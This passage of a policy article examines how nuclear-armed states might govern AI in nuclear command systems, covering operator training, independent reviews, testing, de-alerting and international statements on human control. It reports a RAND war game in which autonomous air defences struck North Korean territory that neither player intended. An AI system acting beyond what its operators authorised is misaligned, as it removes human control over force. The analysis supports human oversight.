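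For leaders, the same proposal favours role-playing games and fiction over lectures. In one game, *Intelligence Rising*, players act as senior American and Chinese officials and decide how to use new AI capabilities. A designer could rewrite it around a decision to use force. The British defence ministry's research laboratory has commissioned short stories about future threats, including one about commanders who are too eager to try out AI and end up breaking the rules of war. Stories may be easier to remember than slides, and a busy minister is more likely to read one than to take a course. But a good exercise makes participants find out for themselves where the machine goes wrong, instead of reading about it.

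The scholars add that education needs support from what they call a challenge function, an organisational habit of questioning assumptions and machine recommendations. In a nuclear conference, this could mean assigning one person to ask what assumptions the software used and which evidence contradicts them. A junior officer in that role would not need unusual courage to raise a doubt, because doing so would be part of the job. The questioning could become a ritual if nobody expected it to change anything, so exercises would have to include cases in which the challenger is right.

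### Independent reviews and tests

Even trained people will miss some errors, and several proposals are meant to find them before a crisis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, periodic and independent examinations of how to protect nuclear weapons and related systems against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried out such a review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

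Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal in September 2026, argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews. Reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as their designers intended, that testing could validate a technology, and that human judgement was central to decisions. Commercial firms now develop AI quickly and largely outside government control, and one model may affect intelligence, cyber defence and targeting at once. Williams also questions what meaningful human control would mean if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, or if AI left so little time for decisions that people needed AI to keep up.

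She writes that many nuclear operators and policymakers do not understand advanced AI. Training might help, but instructors can't teach crews about a connection between systems if they don't know it exists. Nobody at NORAD in 1979 could have taught crews how test data would reach the live display. Outside reviewers might find such a connection, because they can follow data from one organisation's system into another's. They could also check whether a crew's training describes the software the crew uses.

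Such reviews, if held every few years, would miss faults in models that users replace every few months. They are also hard to make independent, because most people with the necessary clearance and knowledge have worked for the organisations under review. Governments can also keep the findings classified, in which case the public would not learn whether anyone had acted on them.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes checking AI tools more continuously, using a standard method to assess each tool's risks before and during its use in NC3 or in the care of the weapons stockpile. Several offices would write the method, including STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the agency that maintains nuclear warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it. The memo also proposes giving AI specialists from that office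 and from DARPA a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior defence and energy officials approve requirements for nuclear weapons. Software that models how warheads age would face lighter rules than software for early warning or decision support.

The part of the memo most relevant to training is a test of operators and software together, in conditions as close as possible to real use, when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. A tool that works well with rested volunteers might do badly on a night shift. Instructors would also learn from the results which mistakes to work on. However, the memo sets no failure rate above which a tool should stay out of service, so a project could go ahead even if crews accepted most of the tool's wrong labels in the test.

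A testing standard would also have to specify when old results expire. Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a weapon is changed, and a nuclear version of that rule could require the crew to retrain at the same time. This would make frequent updates expensive, which might be a serious drawback for an office chatbot but is probably an advantage for a warning system, because crews need time to learn how each version fails.

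### Limits on some uses

Another approach is to keep AI out of tasks for which no amount of testing or training would be enough. The obvious example is leaving the launch decision to a machine, which the fellowship report found no state advocating in 2022. A harder case is software that predicts a nuclear attack before it begins.

The Soviet Union tried a primitive version in the early 1980s. About 300 operatives watched 292 indicators of a Western first strike, from the location of warheads to whether the founding documents of the United States were still on display in Washington. The Soviets then used a computer to try to calculate whether they should strike first. A modern system could process far more data, including troop movements, supplies and communications.

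At workshops in 2020, experts found it hard to believe that any state would attack first based only on an algorithm's forecast. They expected leaders to wait for confirmation from early-warning systems. The fellowship report casts some doubt on this, because waiting for missiles to appear would defeat the purpose of a forecast. Training offers little help, because there is no record of correct and incorrect predictions of nuclear war from which an officer could learn how far to trust one. A rule that no forecast may by itself raise the alert level of nuclear forces would protect even people with no training on the subject.

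Such limits are difficult to enforce between states. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what software a command post is running, and an engineer can change that software overnight. The Federation of American Scientists' memo lists the lack of any way to verify human control among the risks of AI in nuclear forces. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. A state might accept such safeguards even if it could not check the other side's, because it has as much reason as its adversary to fear its own false alarms.

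### More time to decide

Rautenbach would rather change nuclear policy than wait for better AI. He suggests moving away from launch on warning, or taking silo-based missiles off alert so that crews need longer to prepare them. Leaders would then have more time to examine an AI tool's output. The fellowship report adds that if nobody could launch within minutes, the software's speed would matter much less, because the rest of the process would be deliberately slow.

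This remedy doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error at once. A false warning of missile attack becomes evident after half an hour, when no missiles have landed. Waiting would not expose a false intelligence report about an adversary's intentions in the same way, so it could still mislead leaders who had days to consider it.

Podvig has proposed a more modest version, in which states keep their forces off alert most of the time and raise their readiness only in a crisis. The fellowship report cites a finding that half of all false alarms happened in periods of low tension. If crises took up, say, 5% of the time, false alarms would be 19 times as frequent on a crisis day as on an ordinary one. Podvig's plan would guard against false alarms in calm periods but leave forces on alert for the other half, when leaders are most likely to believe a false warning.

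Opponents of lower alert levels worry that if both sides returned to high alert in a crisis, each might see the other's preparations as the start of an attack and hurry to finish first. Silo-based missiles are also vulnerable if they can't launch before enemy warheads arrive, which is one reason they are kept ready. According to the fellowship report, a change is unlikely in the United States because domestic pressure to keep these missiles is strong.

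### The case for speed and for using AI

Supporters of faster systems argue that slow ones weaken deterrence. If an adversary thought it could destroy missiles and command posts before anyone could respond, it would have more reason to try. Hypersonic weapons and attacks from submarines close to the coast shorten the time available to respond. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, when he commanded NORAD, wanted the armed forces to move away from having a human in the loop, because the whole process could come to depend on that person. The fellowship report supports part of this argument. It states that only the ability to respond at the same speed can deter a very fast first strike.

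That goes too far for a country with missile submarines, which an enemy can't reliably find and which could retaliate hours or days later. The report calls these submarines the best current form of deterrence for this reason. The argument for speed is stronger for silo-based missiles, and stronger still for the president and the communication links, because surviving submarines are of little use if nobody can send them orders. The disagreement depends largely on whether command would survive an attack. If it might not, protecting the leadership and its communications would address the problem more directly than asking everyone to decide faster.

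Speed also creates risks that a better-trained operator could not correct in time. In a 2020 war game at RAND, a US research institute, the American and Japanese players set their air defences to operate autonomously. When North Korea unexpectedly fired a missile over Japan, the system shot it down and then struck North Korean territory, which neither player had intended. The game is only an illustration, because players in war games tend to be more aggressive than real leaders and the designers decide how a fictional machine behaves. According to remarks by the Arms Control Association, a faster pace may also weaken human oversight of both military plans and the decisions based on them.

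Another objection is that excluding AI would give up real benefits. AI could reduce false alarms by sorting tracks better, and earlier detection would give leaders some of the extra time that reformers want. AI could also keep communications working under attack, and may be needed to defend against AI-assisted hackers. Scharre and Depp mention that work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity has continued even though the Pentagon has given it low priority. According to an estimate in the fellowship report, machine learning could be added to about 39% of NC3's subsystems, so a total ban would affect many tasks that have little to do with launch decisions.

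These benefits are a good argument against a total ban but a weaker one against training or testing. Every benefit depends on the tool working as its supporters expect and on operators using it well. The delay is easiest to justify for tools whose errors could reach the president within minutes.

### What states have agreed and declared

International statements, like American law, address human control much more than human knowledge. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. France and Britain describe their long-standing policy as human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". This wording would cover a warning officer who checks an AI-generated label, while the US–China wording covers only the leader who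 later acts on it.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which covers nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. It demands human control and oversight over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming this control and stating that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It doesn't prohibit AI in NC3, and like nearly all General Assembly resolutions it isn't legally binding.

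A UN resolution on military use of AI received 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The earlier committee vote was 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

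RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* sets out their reasons. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution ignored the potential benefits of AI for NC3. Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly did. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks beyond NC3 and overlooked differences in how states run and disclose their systems. The Western objection is accurate, since the only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification. But it is an odd reason to reject human control, which all three governments say they already practise.

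The resolution contains nothing about training people. The word "training" appears only in a passage about data. That passage also describes automation bias as affecting "training data and algorithmic design", but better data would not remove a bias in the people who use a tool. A future text could address this omission by asking states to report how they prepare operators. The resolution put the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, which began in September 2026.

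SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that since 2023 governments have also discussed military AI more broadly, at the United Nations and at the REAIM summits. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a non-binding blueprint with nuclear wording close to the French and British version.

The United States and China returned to the subject in September 2026, when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Xinhua also reports that the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports plans to speed up work on military crisis communications.

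The incident channel could be useful if, for example, faulty software caused one side to raise its alert level. Xinhua's summary does not specify whether the channel covers military systems. If it does, its value will depend partly on training, because an operator has to recognise and report a tool's failure before anyone can use the channel to explain it.

In November 2026, after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions that "SI", or superintelligence, makes. He also said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under either wording, involvement does not necessarily mean control, since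 a person who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved. The report mentions neither nuclear weapons nor training, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

| Rule or statement | What people must control or carry out | Mentions training people? |
|---|---|---|
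| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | The use of force by autonomous weapons | Yes, for operators and commanders |
| Political Declaration (2023) | The use of military AI in general | Yes, for users and those who approve use |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 defence act | The execution of the president's nuclear decisions | No |
| US–China affirmation (2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
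| UN resolution 80/23 (2025) | NC3 systems, with or without AI | No |
| US–China understanding (November 2026) | Military decisions, or only major operations | Not in Bessent's account |

The only two texts that mention training do not deal specifically with nuclear weapons, and China and Russia have accepted neither. Adding the Political Declaration's training clause to a future US–China statement would be a small step that would not require inspections or limit any weapon. Each country would benefit if the other's crews were better at recognising a false alarm. The fellowship report suggests that states discuss good practice for AI in NC3, but it cautions that they can't share much about their models without helping an adversary to deceive them. Teaching methods are probably safer to discuss than error rates. American and Chinese instructors could compare how they stage a software failure,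 or how they debrief a crew that has missed one, without revealing their own systems' weaknesses.
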